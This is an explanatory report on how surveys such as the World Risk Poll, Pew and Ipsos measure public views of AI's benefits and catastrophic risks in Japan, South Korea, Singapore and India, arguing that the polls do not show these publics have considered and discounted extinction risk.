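# Public opinion on the benefits and catastrophic risks of AI in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India

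## What the polls measure and the claim they are used to support

Most public opinion research on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of surveys in which people in many countries answer the same questions. Most of the large surveys include Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India. Four series provide most of the comparable figures: the World Risk Poll, funded by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity; the international surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American research institute; the AI Monitor of Ipsos, a commercial polling company; and a study of trust in AI by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne.

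Governments and companies use such polls to judge how readily people will adopt AI. Commentators also cite them in debates about its dangers. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Polls in which Asian respondents are optimistic about AI can look like evidence that they have heard such warnings and dismissed them.

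The claim to test is that the publics of Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India discount extinction risk from AI, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Discounting a risk means having considered it and judged it unlikely or unimportant. People who have never heard of the risk have not discounted it, and a lack of polling is not evidence that the public has.

### Who makes the claim

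No named author appears to make this claim in full, for all four countries and based on polls. The closest statements are about Japan. In a Wired essay, *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, Ito (2018) wrote that the Japanese have "no fear of our new robot overlords" and are rather looking forward to them. He argued that in Shinto, spirits live in everything, including rocks and tools, so a machine with something like a mind doesn't threaten anyone's idea of what makes humans special. He also argued that Western societies have feared an uprising ever since they enslaved people on an industrial scale, and he suspected they now project that fear onto robots. Ito cited no survey, and the line about overlords is partly a joke.

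Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo who takes the danger seriously, listed reasons in a forum comment why Japan tends to be passive in discussions of existential risk (the usual name for threats to humanity's survival). One cultural reason is that polytheism and friendly robots in anime incline people to see AI as a partner and so to underestimate the risk, which comes close to discounting it. But he also listed poor awareness of how feasible human-level AI might be, and that most of the discussion takes place in English. Those two reasons describe people who have not encountered the argument.

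A June 2025 column, carried by both The Japan Times (2025) and the Indian broadcaster NDTV, began with the 2023 extinction statement and reported Yamakawa's contrast between America's Terminator and Japan's Astro Boy. The columnist then found "some truth to this cultural embrace" and offered one piece of evidence, an Ipsos figure on how few Japanese respondents say that products using AI make them nervous. The columnist was using an answer about products to support a point about killer machines, which the respondents had not been asked about.

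The same step is bolder in writing about China. The Old North Whale Review's *Why the West Fears AI and China Doesn't* pairs a poll on benefits and harms with the remark that the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, rarely start serious conversation in China, "not in the public, not in the industry". David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, drew the inference in the opposite direction. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he cited the gap between Chinese and American answers as proof that donors who fund work on existential risk had soured Americans on AI with "propaganda money". On this view, people are optimistic about AI unless someone frightens them. Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, makes a milder version of the argument in *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It* (2025), which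 blames hype about AI's danger, much of it from the AI companies themselves, for part of the distrust in the United States and Europe. Neither man's argument singles out any of the four countries.

Many people make the weaker claim, that Asia is optimistic about AI. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, saw "enormous optimism and trust" in India when he spoke at the AI summit in New Delhi, according to Business Today's *Enormous optimism in India vs anxiety in Western countries* (2026). A columnist in The Manila Times (2026) called South Korea and India "far more excited" than the United States. Michelle Kim titled an article in MIT Technology Review *Why do South Koreans love AI so much?*, according to the aggregator PulseAugur. Researchers who publish polls use similar language. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, describes Southeast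 Asian countries, including Singapore, as "among the world's most optimistic about AI". Pew headed its summary *People globally offer mixed views of the impact of artificial intelligence* with the finding that majorities in most Asian publics see AI as a good thing for society.

Some analysts doubt even this weaker claim. *AI Pessimism in Japan*, from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Tokyo think tank, treats Japanese pessimism about AI as the thing to explain. Roupakia, writing for a policy group at the University of Cambridge, found a "cautious or uncertain outlook" in Southeast Asia in World Risk Poll data. Opinion varies across Asia, and Japan fits the generalisation worst.

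Some Indian officials and experts have also made statements that sound like discounting. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI at the New Delhi summit, told the Carnegie India podcast that opening a discussion in the Global South with a "0.0001 percent existential risk from AI" would be the wrong way to frame it (Singh and Ravindran (2026), *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, machine-made transcript). He was talking about priorities, and argued that countries that could use AI for basic health care and schooling should start there. His remark is not evidence of what Indians at large believe, though the public may hear less about extinction if leaders choose to talk about other things. The Navhind Times' *AI: The double-edged sword* similarly suggests that India's more hopeful public tone "often reflects position", since the laboratories that build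 the most powerful systems are mostly in the United States and people near them feel the worry more keenly.

### Four things a poll can measure

Polls on AI measure at least four different things, and much of the confusion comes from treating every favourable answer as the same kind of answer.

The most common subject is how people feel about AI products. Ipsos asks people whether they agree that "products and services using AI make me excited", and asks the same about "nervous". Respondents are presumably thinking of chatbots, translation apps or shopping recommendations. An older survey, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), covered 10,005 people in eight countries, including South Korea and India, and sorted their reactions into the four sentiments in its title.

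People can forecast AI's net effect on society without having strong feelings about it. In the World Risk Poll, interviewers asked whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions ..." would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Someone who gives AI a 95% chance of making life better and a 5% chance of killing everybody could honestly answer "mostly help", even though that estimate of extinction risk would alarm most governments.

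Questions about trust in institutions concern the people in charge of AI. Pew asked respondents how much they trust their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. Commentators often use trust to explain excitement. The columnist in The Manila Times does so, as does FlowingData (2026), a statistics site, in its summary of Rina Chandran's reporting for the magazine Rest of World. That explanation may be right, but a Singaporean's trust in the government to write sensible rules does not show whether they think a system built in California could escape everyone's control.

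The perceived chance of catastrophe is the only one of the four that bears directly on the claim, and pollsters ask about it least. Measuring it requires a question that names the outcome and asks how likely or how worrying it is. Ipsos came close to asking such a question in its predictions survey for 2023, which reached 24,471 adults in 34 countries. The World Economic Forum (2023) used the survey in an article on fears about AI.

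A low figure for fear of extinction from AI could arise in three ways. An engineer in Bengaluru may have read the arguments and think them wrong, which is discounting. A retired farmer in Bihar may never have come across the idea that software could threaten humanity, and so pick "not worried" or give no answer. Or a commentator may have inferred the low figure from a poll that never asked about extinction, because it listed only other worries, such as job losses, fraud and privacy, or asked only about products.

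Questions about awareness help distinguish people who reject a claim from people who have not heard it. Pew Research Center asked people whether they had heard or read a lot, a little or nothing at all about AI. But people can hear about AI without hearing the argument that it might end human life, so a high awareness score does not show whether they have rejected that argument or never heard it.

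General nervousness about AI, even where it is high, is a poor substitute for a question about catastrophic risk. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much of the work on existential risk), told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern "cheating, bias, job loss". If he is right about Americans, those who say they are nervous are mostly worried about jobs, and calmer answers in Japan may show only that fewer people there expect to lose theirs.

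### Wording, samples and missing answers

Pew uses a balance question, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life leaves people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Ipsos uses separate-agreement questions, which ask about one feeling at a time. An office worker in Seoul who enjoys using a chatbot but suspects that it will take her job would have to pick a side or choose "equally" in Pew's survey. In the Ipsos survey, she could agree both that AI excites her and that it makes her nervous. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that the same people often feel both. The two formats can therefore give different impressions of the same public, as the results for Japan and South Korea clearly show.

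Poll results depend partly on who answers. In a probability sample, nearly every adult has a known chance of selection. For example, a computer dials random telephone numbers across Japan, or interviewers visit randomly chosen homes in Indian villages and towns. An online panel consists of people who have signed up to take surveys on the internet. The polling company invites members until it has filled its quotas, such as a set number of women aged 35 to 44.

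With a probability sample, statisticians can work out how far chance alone might push a result. For a simple random sample of 1,000 people and a result near 50%, the margin at the usual 95% level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.031,$$

or about three percentage points either way, and somewhat more with the clustered designs that national surveys tend to use. No such formula covers the people who never join a panel. Ipsos itself describes its respondents in India and Singapore as more urban, educated or affluent than the population (a connected sample), which affects how far their answers stand for the country.

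The don't-know rate is the share of respondents who give no opinion or decline to answer. Overlooking it can lead readers to misinterpret a headline. Take an invented poll in which 20% say that AI might wipe out humanity, 30% say that it could not, and 50% do not know. A newspaper could accurately report that only one person in five fears extinction, but readers might wrongly assume that the other 80% reject the idea, when only 30% do. If $y$ is the share saying yes, $n$ the share saying no and $d$ the don't-know rate, the yes share among people with an opinion is $y/(y+n)$, here 40%. If everyone had answered yes or no, the yes share could have been anywhere from $y$ to $y+d$, here from 20% to 70%.

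People who don't answer a poll question also differ from those who do. Pew Research Center (2025) noted that in several countries people who go online less often were less likely to answer its question on excitement and concern.

The last distinction is between catastrophic risk and extinction risk. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or lasting damage on a national or world scale, and extinction risk is its extreme case. If terrorists used an AI system to design a virus that killed twenty million people before doctors contained it, that would be a catastrophe but not extinction. Governments have tended to use the broader term. At the first AI safety summit, in Britain in 2023, they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as quoted by the Atlantic Council, whereas the researchers and executives had written "extinction" that same year. A respondent might well expect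 a catastrophe like the virus but think extinction absurd, so a poll about one risk cannot replace a poll about the other.

### The main surveys

The table sets out the surveys that supply most of the figures for the four countries.

| Survey | Years | Mode of interview | Sample size and reach | Which of the four countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Risk Poll | 2019, then every two years | Telephone or face-to-face, depending on the country | 154,195 people in 142 countries (2019) | All four |
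| Pew science survey | 2019–20 | Telephone or face-to-face, depending on the country | 20 publics | All four |
| Pew global survey | 2025 | Telephone in Japan and South Korea, face-to-face in India | 28,333 adults outside the United States; 25 countries in all | Japan, South Korea and India |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | Yearly, 2022–2026 | Online panels, with some face-to-face interviews in India | About 23,000 adults in 2025; 32 countries in 2026 | All four in 2025 |
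| KPMG and University of Melbourne | 2024–25 | Online panels | About 48,000 people in 47 countries | All four |

The World Risk Poll's size comes from The Next Web's report on an Oxford analysis of the AI question. The figure for Pew's 2025 survey comes from Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), which describes all the interviews as telephone calls. That is true for Japan and South Korea but not for India.

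Pew's 2025 survey did not include Singapore, although its science survey five years earlier did. Recent comparisons between Singapore and the other three countries therefore rely heavily on the online panels of Ipsos and of the KPMG study.

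## The World Risk Poll: will AI mostly help or mostly harm?

Gallup carries out the World Risk Poll by adding the Lloyd's Register Foundation's questions to its own World Poll. It has asked people in all four countries about AI twice, in 2019 and 2021. Both rounds came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so few respondents can have had a chatbot in mind.

### The question

In 2021, interviewers told respondents that there are now "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", something "often known as artificial intelligence". They then asked whether AI would "mostly HELP or mostly HARM people in this country in the next 20 years", and told people with no opinion to "please just say so".

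Interviewers could record six answers: mostly help, mostly harm, no opinion, neither, don't know and refused. The questionnaire printed in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) puts the last three in brackets, which usually means interviewers accept those answers but don't offer them. So respondents were offered "no opinion" but not "neither". This matters when comparing these results with an online panel, where people choose from the answers shown.

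The 2019 question lacked the words "on their own" and listed AI third, after genetically modified food and nuclear power (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2019). If a respondent asked what a term meant, the interviewer could only tell them to think about it as they understood it. In 2021 AI had its own question, but it came straight after one about driverless cars, and internet users had also just answered questions about the theft and misuse of their personal data. Nobody has measured how these changes affected the answers. They probably had some effect, since AI may look fairly harmless beside genetically modified food, which 48% of people worldwide expected to mostly harm their country.

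### The interviews

*Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020) describes the first wave. It was written for the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance, which advises governments on using AI. Gallup interviewed 154,195 people aged 15 and over in 142 countries between May 2019 and January 2020, with at least 1,000 in each country.

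Every country had a probability sample, so chance alone should rarely shift its results by more than three or four points. Refusals could distort them further. Gallup does not publish response rates by country, but the median rate by region ranged from 6% in North America to 80% in Middle and Western Africa.

The second wave covered 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories, including all four discussed here. The pandemic disrupted the interviewing.

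### Japan and South Korea

In 2021, South Koreans gave the most favourable answers in the world, measured by the gap between the share who said AI would mostly help (70%) and the share who said it would mostly harm (15%). Japan came second, with 62% and 13%. Another 14% of South Koreans and 20% of Japanese had no opinion or did not know, and the remaining 1% and 5%, approximately, said "neither" or refused to answer.

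Worldwide, 39% said AI would mostly help and 28% said it would mostly harm. Another 22% had no opinion, 8% did not know or refused to answer, and 2% said neither.

The table compares the two countries with China, three Asian regions and the world. The regional figures for 2019 come from Neudert and colleagues. The world figures cover the countries that Gallup surveyed both times.

| Place | Mostly help, 2019 | Mostly harm, 2019 | Mostly help, 2021 | Mostly harm, 2021 |
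|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | not in the report | not in the report | 70% | 15% |
| Japan | not in the report | not in the report | 62% | 13% |
| China | 59% | 9% | 56% | 13% |
| Eastern Asia | 59% | 11% | 57% | 13% |
| Southeastern Asia | 37% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| Southern Asia | 31% | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| World | 40% | 30% | 39% | 28% |

India and Singapore have no row because the Foundation's two reports give no shares for them. The 2019 report plots Japan, India and Singapore on a scatter chart of fear of harm from AI against trust in scientists, but doesn't give their numbers. Across all countries, people were more likely to expect harm where trust in scientists was low. The shares for India and Singapore are in the full country data, which is free to download from Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Data* page. The regional averages narrow the possible range somewhat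 for India but are almost useless for Singapore.

### What the regional averages hide

Commentators often quote the Eastern Asian average as if it described Japan and South Korea. It mostly describes China, because Gallup weights each country by population. China has roughly 1.41 billion of the 1.62 billion people in the region, which in 2021 also took in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Mongolia. With rounded weights, China, Japan and South Korea supply

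$$0.87 \times 56 + 0.08 \times 62 + 0.03 \times 70 \approx 56$$

of the region's 57 points, and China alone supplies about 49 of them. Japan and South Korea taken together come out at about 64% help and 14% harm.

The regional average slightly understated optimism in Japan and South Korea in 2021, but in 2019 it probably understated worry there by a lot. China's harm share was 9% in 2019 and the region's was 11%. China's neighbours have so little weight in the average that their combined harm share must have been around 24% to raise it by two points. Rounding in the published figures makes anything from about 17% to 31% possible, and the estimate assumes that the region covered the same countries in both waves. Using the 11% figure for Japan in 2019 may therefore have understated its harm share by a factor of two.

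The same method works for India, which has about three-quarters of the population of Southern Asia as Gallup defines it. In 2021, 31% of people in that region said AI would mostly help. Even if nobody in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal, Sri Lanka or Afghanistan had said so, India's share would have been only about 42%, so the true figure was presumably lower. If Indians answered much like their neighbours, slightly more of them expected harm than help, and a third took neither side.

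This result does not fit the picture of an India enthusiastic about AI. It also differs from the Pew Research Center survey of late 2019 and early 2020, in which 67% of Indians said that AI had been a good thing for society. Pew's figures for South Korea (69%) and Japan (65%) are close to the World Risk Poll's, so the surveys differ mainly on India. Pew asked about AI's effects so far, whereas Gallup's interviewers asked about the next 20 years and invited people to say that they had no opinion. That option probably explains some of the gap, because many Indians in 2021 had little basis for an opinion. Only 31% of people in Southern Asia, and only 19% of women there, had used the internet in the previous month.

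Roupakia reported that 36% of men and 30% of women in Southeast Asia expected AI to mostly help, against 42% and 35% worldwide. These figures fairly describe a region dominated by Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam, but they are not evidence that Singaporeans are cautious, because Singapore has less than 1% of the region's population and its answers would hardly move the average. The 2021 report lists the ten countries where "help" led "harm" by the most. Singapore is not among them, so its lead was no bigger than the 34 points of Iceland, in tenth place. A lead of that size would still be large by world standards.

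### Why the countries differ

Seven of those ten countries are in northern Europe: Finland, Sweden, Germany, Norway, Estonia, Denmark and Iceland. Finland's answers (67% help, 19% harm) are nearly the same as South Korea's. Anyone who attributes Japanese and Korean optimism to Shinto or friendly robots in anime also has to explain why Finns are similarly optimistic.

Lloyd's Register Foundation's analysts prefer an economic explanation, in which people in countries that build a technology expect to share in the wealth it creates, while people elsewhere are only customers and notice the disruption. *A Digital World*, the Foundation's online summary, adds that familiarity may build confidence. The United States fits neither idea well. It leads the field, yet 32% of Americans expected AI to mostly help and 34% expected it to mostly harm.

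The analysts point to religion as the explanation. Worldwide, 32% of people who said religion was important in their daily lives expected AI to mostly help, compared with 48% of those who said it was not. The difference remained when the analysts looked only at people with internet access and a degree or other post-secondary education (47% against 64%). Religion was important to 58% of Americans but only 17% of people in Eastern Asia. Religion might also help explain why Southern Asia was much less hopeful, though the Foundation did not test this there.

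A country's income is a weaker guide to its people's views on AI than the 2021 poll suggests. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that about a third of people in low-income and lower-middle-income countries expected AI to mostly cause harm that year. In 2019, people in rich and poor countries were about equally likely to expect it to mostly help, at 44% and 45%.

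Africa accounts for much of that change. In 2019, 41% of Africans expected help and 31% harm. In 2021, more people expected harm than help in all four of Gallup's African regions. The world average barely moved because other regions shifted the other way. Africans are unlikely to have changed their minds so fast about a technology that few of them had knowingly used. The new wording, the new place in the questionnaire and the disrupted interviewing are more plausible causes, and any of them could have affected the Asian results too. Small movements between the waves, such as the rise in China's harm share from 9% to 13%, are therefore weak evidence of changes in opinion.

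### Driverless cars and personal data

The poll's question about self-driving cars comes closest to testing how people feel about trusting their lives to a machine. Interviewers asked people to imagine that cars could drive themselves within a few years, then asked whether they would feel safe in one without a human driver. Worldwide, 27% said yes and 65% said no.

In every country, more people said they would feel unsafe than safe. Denmark had the highest share who would feel safe, at 45%. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India were all outside the top ten, which ended with Iran and Nepal at 38%, so the share in each was 38% or lower.

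In South Korea, seven in ten people thought AI would mostly help the country, but fewer than four in ten would have felt safe in a car driven by it. Many people must therefore have expected AI to help the country without feeling safe in a car it drove, and these views are consistent.

The 2021 interviewers also asked internet users how worried they were that someone might steal their personal information, or that companies or the government might use it without permission. Majorities in Southeastern Asia were very worried about each of these. In Japan, 36% of internet users who lacked confidence in the national government were very worried that it might use their information without permission, compared with 12% of those who had confidence in it.

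### The Oxford reading: East against West

Neudert and colleagues reanalysed the 2019 data, breaking down the AI question by region and occupation. Executives and officials were the most hopeful, with 47% expecting AI to mostly help, while construction and manufacturing workers were among the least hopeful, at 35%. Farmers, fishermen and other agricultural workers were the least likely to expect harm (28%) but the most likely to say they did not know (17%). Low worry went with low familiarity in this group, which is relevant to India because it has so many farmers.

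The paper helped to establish the idea of a split between East and West. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI, finds new Oxford study* (2020), said that populations in the West were generally more worried about AI than those in the East. The averages for Eastern and Southeastern Asia support this, but the average for Southern Asia does not. The paper concluded that respondents in "South and East Asia" were much more likely than North Americans and western Europeans to see AI as beneficial, but in its table 31% of South Asians expected AI to help, compared with 41% of North Americans and 38% of Europeans.

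The press release also misdescribed the answers. It described the 47% of North Americans who had said "mostly harm" as "worried about use of AI in public life", though the interviewers had not mentioned public life. It said that only 9% of Chinese people "perceive AI as risky", but those respondents had said that AI would do more harm than good, and a person can think a technology is risky and still worth having.

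In the Oxford table, between 12% and 21% of people in each region said "neither", whereas the Foundation found only 2% worldwide in 2021. The table has no column for "no opinion", so it must include those answers under either "neither" or "don't know". The "neither" column probably contains many people who had no view, and it would be a mistake to read it as a considered middle position.

### Has Gallup asked again?

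The World Risk Poll probably has no answers to its AI question from after 2021, at least up to the 2023 wave. The Foundation's data now include interviews from 2023 with more than 147,000 people in 142 countries, which it used for its 2024 reports. The data extract by Our World in Data (2023), a research site that charts global statistics, has the AI question for 2019 and 2021 only, but the site retrieved the data in June 2023, too early to show whether the 2023 wave included the question. Roupakia's note is better evidence. She published it in November 2024, after describing the 2024 edition of the poll, yet her world figures for men and women are exactly those of 2021. She would presumably have used newer answers if they had been available.

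The Foundation also planned a wave for 2025, and it adds data to its public files only as it publishes each report, so a third reading may still appear. Until then, the World Risk Poll records opinion from before most people had used a chatbot.

### Help, harm and a small chance of disaster

How much we can infer about a respondent's fear of catastrophe from a "mostly help" answer depends on how she understood "mostly". Suppose she gives a probability $p$ to AI causing a catastrophe in her country within 20 years. If she took the question to mean "which is more likely?", she would say "mostly help" for any $p$ below one half.

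She might instead weigh the size of the outcomes. Suppose that she values the ordinary benefits of AI at $b$ and the loss from a catastrophe at $L$. She would say "mostly help" only if

$$(1-p)\,b > p\,L, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p < \frac{b}{b+L}.$$

If she thinks the catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as the benefits would be good, $p$ has to be below about 1% for her to answer favourably. On this reading, we could learn a lot from a favourable answer. But interviewers did not ask people how they reached their answers, and few people are likely to weigh the outcomes this way on the telephone.

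Anyone who thought an AI catastrophe in their own country was more likely than not by about 2041 would hardly have answered "mostly help" in the poll. So at most 30% of South Koreans and 38% of Japanese can have believed that in 2021, and surely far fewer did. But warnings about extinction rarely depend on it being the most likely outcome. Many people who give such warnings would put the chance at 10% or less and still think it intolerable.

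The 2019 question about nuclear power is a useful comparison because nuclear disasters are widely known. Worldwide, 40% said nuclear power would mostly help their country and 29% said it would mostly harm it, almost the same as for AI. People could answer "mostly help" without dismissing the possibility of a meltdown.

The phrases "in this country" and "in the next 20 years" narrow the answer further. They lead people to think of jobs, hospitals and factories at home, and a Singaporean who expects trouble in 2060 could honestly leave it out of their answer. "Mostly harm" is also a poor measure of fear of extinction. When the Foundation's analysts consider what harm from AI might mean, they mainly discuss biased decisions in hiring, lending and policing, and jobs lost to automation. Respondents who expected harm may well have been thinking of the same things.

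## Pew: concern and excitement in national samples

The World Risk Poll's latest published data on AI are from 2021. Pew has surveyed people about AI more recently, since chatbots became common, and it uses national samples instead of online panels. Its figures are probably the best guide to how the whole adult public in Japan, South Korea and India now feels about AI.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a survey that ran in 24 countries from 8 January to 26 April 2025, alongside separate surveys in the United States. Interviewers surveyed people by telephone in Japan and South Korea and face to face in India. On average, about 1,180 adults took part in each country outside the United States.

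### Excited, concerned or both

Pew asked people how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel". The table shows the three possible answers, with figures from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025), which also counts people who gave no answer. The table includes the United States for comparison.

| Country | More excited | More concerned | Equally both | No answer |
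|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 22% | 16% | 61% | 1% |
| Japan | 16% | 28% | 55% | 1% |
| India | 16% | 19% | 39% | 26% |
| United States | 10% | 50% | 38% | 1% |

The most common answer in Japan, South Korea and India was being equally concerned and excited about AI. South Koreans and Japanese chose it more often than people anywhere else in the survey. Only 39% of Indians surveyed chose it, but that is 53% of those who answered the question.

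These publics stood out for how few people were mainly concerned. Of the 25 countries, South Korea had the lowest share, India the second lowest and Japan the sixth lowest. Their levels of excitement were not unusual. The median excited share across the 25 countries was 16%, the same as in Japan and India, and Swedes were as excited as South Koreans. The Manila Times columnist called South Korea and India "far more excited" than the United States, but the differences in concern were larger. Excitement was 12 points higher in South Korea than in the United States and 6 points higher in India, while concern was 34 and 31 points lower.

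South Korea and Israel were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. To see whether chance could produce a gap like South Korea's, take two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ from one random sample of $n$ people. The margin on the difference between them, at the usual 95% level, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2}{n}}.$$

With $n = 1{,}180$, this gives about 3.5 points for both South Korea and India. South Korea's 6-point lead for excitement is larger than that, though not by much after allowing for the more complicated designs of real surveys. India's 3-point lead for concern could easily be a tie.

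In India, 26% gave no answer, the largest share in any country. Even if all of them had been mainly concerned, India's figure would have been 45%, still below the American one. But Indians were not necessarily less concerned than the Japanese, or than people in the median country, where 34% were mainly concerned.

### What "equally" might mean

How worried Japan looks compared with the United States depends heavily on how one counts people who said they were equally concerned and excited about AI. Grouping them with the concerned makes the two countries look similar, at 83% of Japanese adults and 88% of Americans. Grouping them with the excited makes Japan look much more enthusiastic, at 71% against 48%. Pew's question did not measure how strong either feeling was, so "equally" covers people who are both thrilled and frightened as well as people who are mildly curious and mildly uneasy.

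The "equally" answer may also include people with no strong feelings either way, since the question offered no option for them. Pew also asked the same people whom they trusted to regulate AI, and this time interviewers offered "not sure" as an answer. Between 20% and 37% of Japanese respondents chose it, depending on which government they were judging, as did 15% to 24% of South Koreans. Regulation is a harder subject, which must explain part of the increase from 1%, but some of those who said "equally" would probably have said "not sure" if interviewers had offered it.

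The order of the answers could also matter. In the American version, the order of the two one-sided answers varies, but "equally" always comes last (Pew Research Center, 2026). If interviewers in Japan and South Korea also read it last, some people on the telephone may have picked it because they had just heard it.

The words "in daily life" also lead people to think of chatbots, customer service and software at work rather than extinction. The low share of concerned people in South Korea is therefore not evidence that Koreans have considered the risk of extinction and dismissed it, nor does the high share in the United States show that Americans fear it.

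### How much people had heard

Just before asking how people felt about AI, interviewers described it as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked how much people had heard or read about it. Most of the answers can be compared directly with those in the previous table because Pew asked everyone both questions.

| Country | A lot | A little | Nothing at all | No answer | Gave a feeling without having reported hearing of AI (minimum) |
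|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 21% | 57% | 21% | 1% | about 21% |
| Japan | 53% | 36% | 11% | 0% | about 10% |
| India | 14% | 32% | 35% | 19% | about 28% |

The last column subtracts the share of adults who had heard at least a little about AI from the share who said how its growing use made them feel. In India these shares were 46% and 74%, so at least 28% of adults answered without having said they had heard of AI. These people were reacting to a one-sentence description of software that recognises speech and pictures. It is very unlikely that anyone had warned them that such software could end human life, so their answers do not show that they had discounted such a warning.

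In Japan, 53% had heard a lot about AI, the highest share in the survey, ahead of France's 52%. South Korea's share is surprisingly low for such a connected country. Two-thirds of the countries surveyed had a larger share than South Korea, and the reason is age. Among South Koreans under 35, 52% had heard a lot, compared with 23% of those aged 35 to 49 and 6% of those aged 50 and over. The 46-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups was the second largest in the survey, after Greece's.

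In Japan, the share who had heard a lot about AI fell with age, from 77% of the youngest group to 65% of the middle group and 39% of people over 50. In India it fell from 19% to 11% and then 9%, so even young Indians were less likely to have heard a lot than Japanese people over 50. Older Indians were also less likely than young ones to answer the question.

Older people were more concerned about AI than younger people in Japan, but Pew found no statistically significant age gap on concern in South Korea or India. Among Japanese people aged 50 and over, 38% were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of those aged 35 to 49 and 14% of those under 35. Pew doesn't name Japan among the countries where older people were less likely to answer, so missing answers probably don't explain the gap. The national figure of 28% therefore averages a fairly worried older half and a much less worried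 younger half.

People who had heard more about AI tended to be more excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. This could support the discounting claim, since the Koreans most likely to have heard the warnings were the most excited. However, they were also much younger and probably used AI more. Pew did not ask what people had heard, which might have been news about Samsung's chips and new chatbots rather than warnings.

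### The question from 2019 and 2020

Five years earlier, Pew had asked a different question, whose results commentators usually quote as evidence of Asian optimism. Funk, Tyson and colleagues (2020), in *Science and Scientists Held in High Esteem Across Global Publics*, describe the survey, which covered 20 publics between October 2019 and March 2020. Interviewers again met Indians face to face and telephoned people in Japan, South Korea and, this time, Singapore. They described AI as computer systems designed to imitate human behaviour, and asked whether its development had mostly been good or bad for society.

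Singaporeans were the most favourable of the four, with 72% saying AI had been a good thing, compared with 69% in South Korea, 67% in India and 65% in Japan. Across the Asia-Pacific publics, a median of about two-thirds said it had been a good thing and 20% said it had been a bad thing. The European median for "good" was 47%, the same as the US share.

Men were more positive about AI than women in Japan (73% against 56%) and South Korea (77% against 61%). Majorities in Japan (68%), South Korea (62%) and Singapore (61%) also called using robots to automate jobs a good thing. Pew does not list India among the Asian publics with a majority in favour, so many of the Indians who approved of AI in general must have been less sure about robots that take people's jobs.

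Japan's figures of 65% in the 2019–20 survey and 16% in the 2025 survey should not be read as a trend in enthusiasm, mainly because the two questions treated people with mixed feelings very differently. In 2019–20 interviewers offered only "good" and "bad" as answers. Pew Research Center explains that they recorded "both" or "neither" if a respondent volunteered it, and few people did. Across the 20 publics, the medians were 53% for good and 33% for bad. In 2025 the mixed answer was one of the three on offer, and it was the most popular.

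If Pew had made people choose between a favourable and an unfavourable view of AI in 2025, the favourable share would have been somewhere between the share who were mainly excited and the combined share who were either mainly excited or equally excited and concerned. That range is 16% to 71% for Japan and 22% to 83% for South Korea. The older figures of 65% and 69% fall inside these ranges, so the data are compatible with both a collapse in optimism and no change.

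In India the range is 16% to 55%, below the earlier figure of 67%. But the people who gave no answer in 2025 could account for the difference, so this isn't good evidence of a decline either.

The subject of the question also changed. The 2019 survey asked whether AI had been good for society, and a person could say yes while disliking the technology personally. The 2025 survey asked how respondents themselves felt about AI's spread into daily life. ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys. A Japanese pensioner in 2019 might have pictured a factory robot or a program that plays Go, while her daughter in 2025 would think of a chatbot, so they would have been answering about different things even if the wording had been identical.

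The awareness figures cast some doubt on the older Indian result in particular. In 2025, only 46% of Indian adults said they had heard even a little about AI. If awareness was no higher in 2019–20, before ChatGPT, as seems very likely, at least a fifth of Indian adults called AI good for society without having heard of it before the interview. It is easy and polite to agree that a newly described invention has been good for society. The 67% is therefore weak evidence of a considered judgement about AI's benefits, and even weaker evidence of one about its dangers.

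### The 2026 survey

Pew asked about the subject again between 8 February and 13 May 2026 and published the results in September. The survey covered 42,151 adults in 36 countries, including all four discussed here, plus a separate sample of Americans. Pew had asked the question about concern and excitement with the same wording a year earlier in 24 of the countries outside the United States, including Japan, South Korea and India, so there is a short trend for those three.

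Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) found that 61% of people in South Korea were equally concerned and excited and 21% were mainly excited, almost exactly as before. At most 18% were therefore mainly concerned, compared with a median of 37% across all 37 countries. The five countries where concern rose significantly were Sweden, Poland, the Netherlands, Hungary and Australia. In Japan, younger adults became more likely to be mainly concerned, though they were still less worried than older people. They are a small group within a national sample, so a single year's rise needs confirming.

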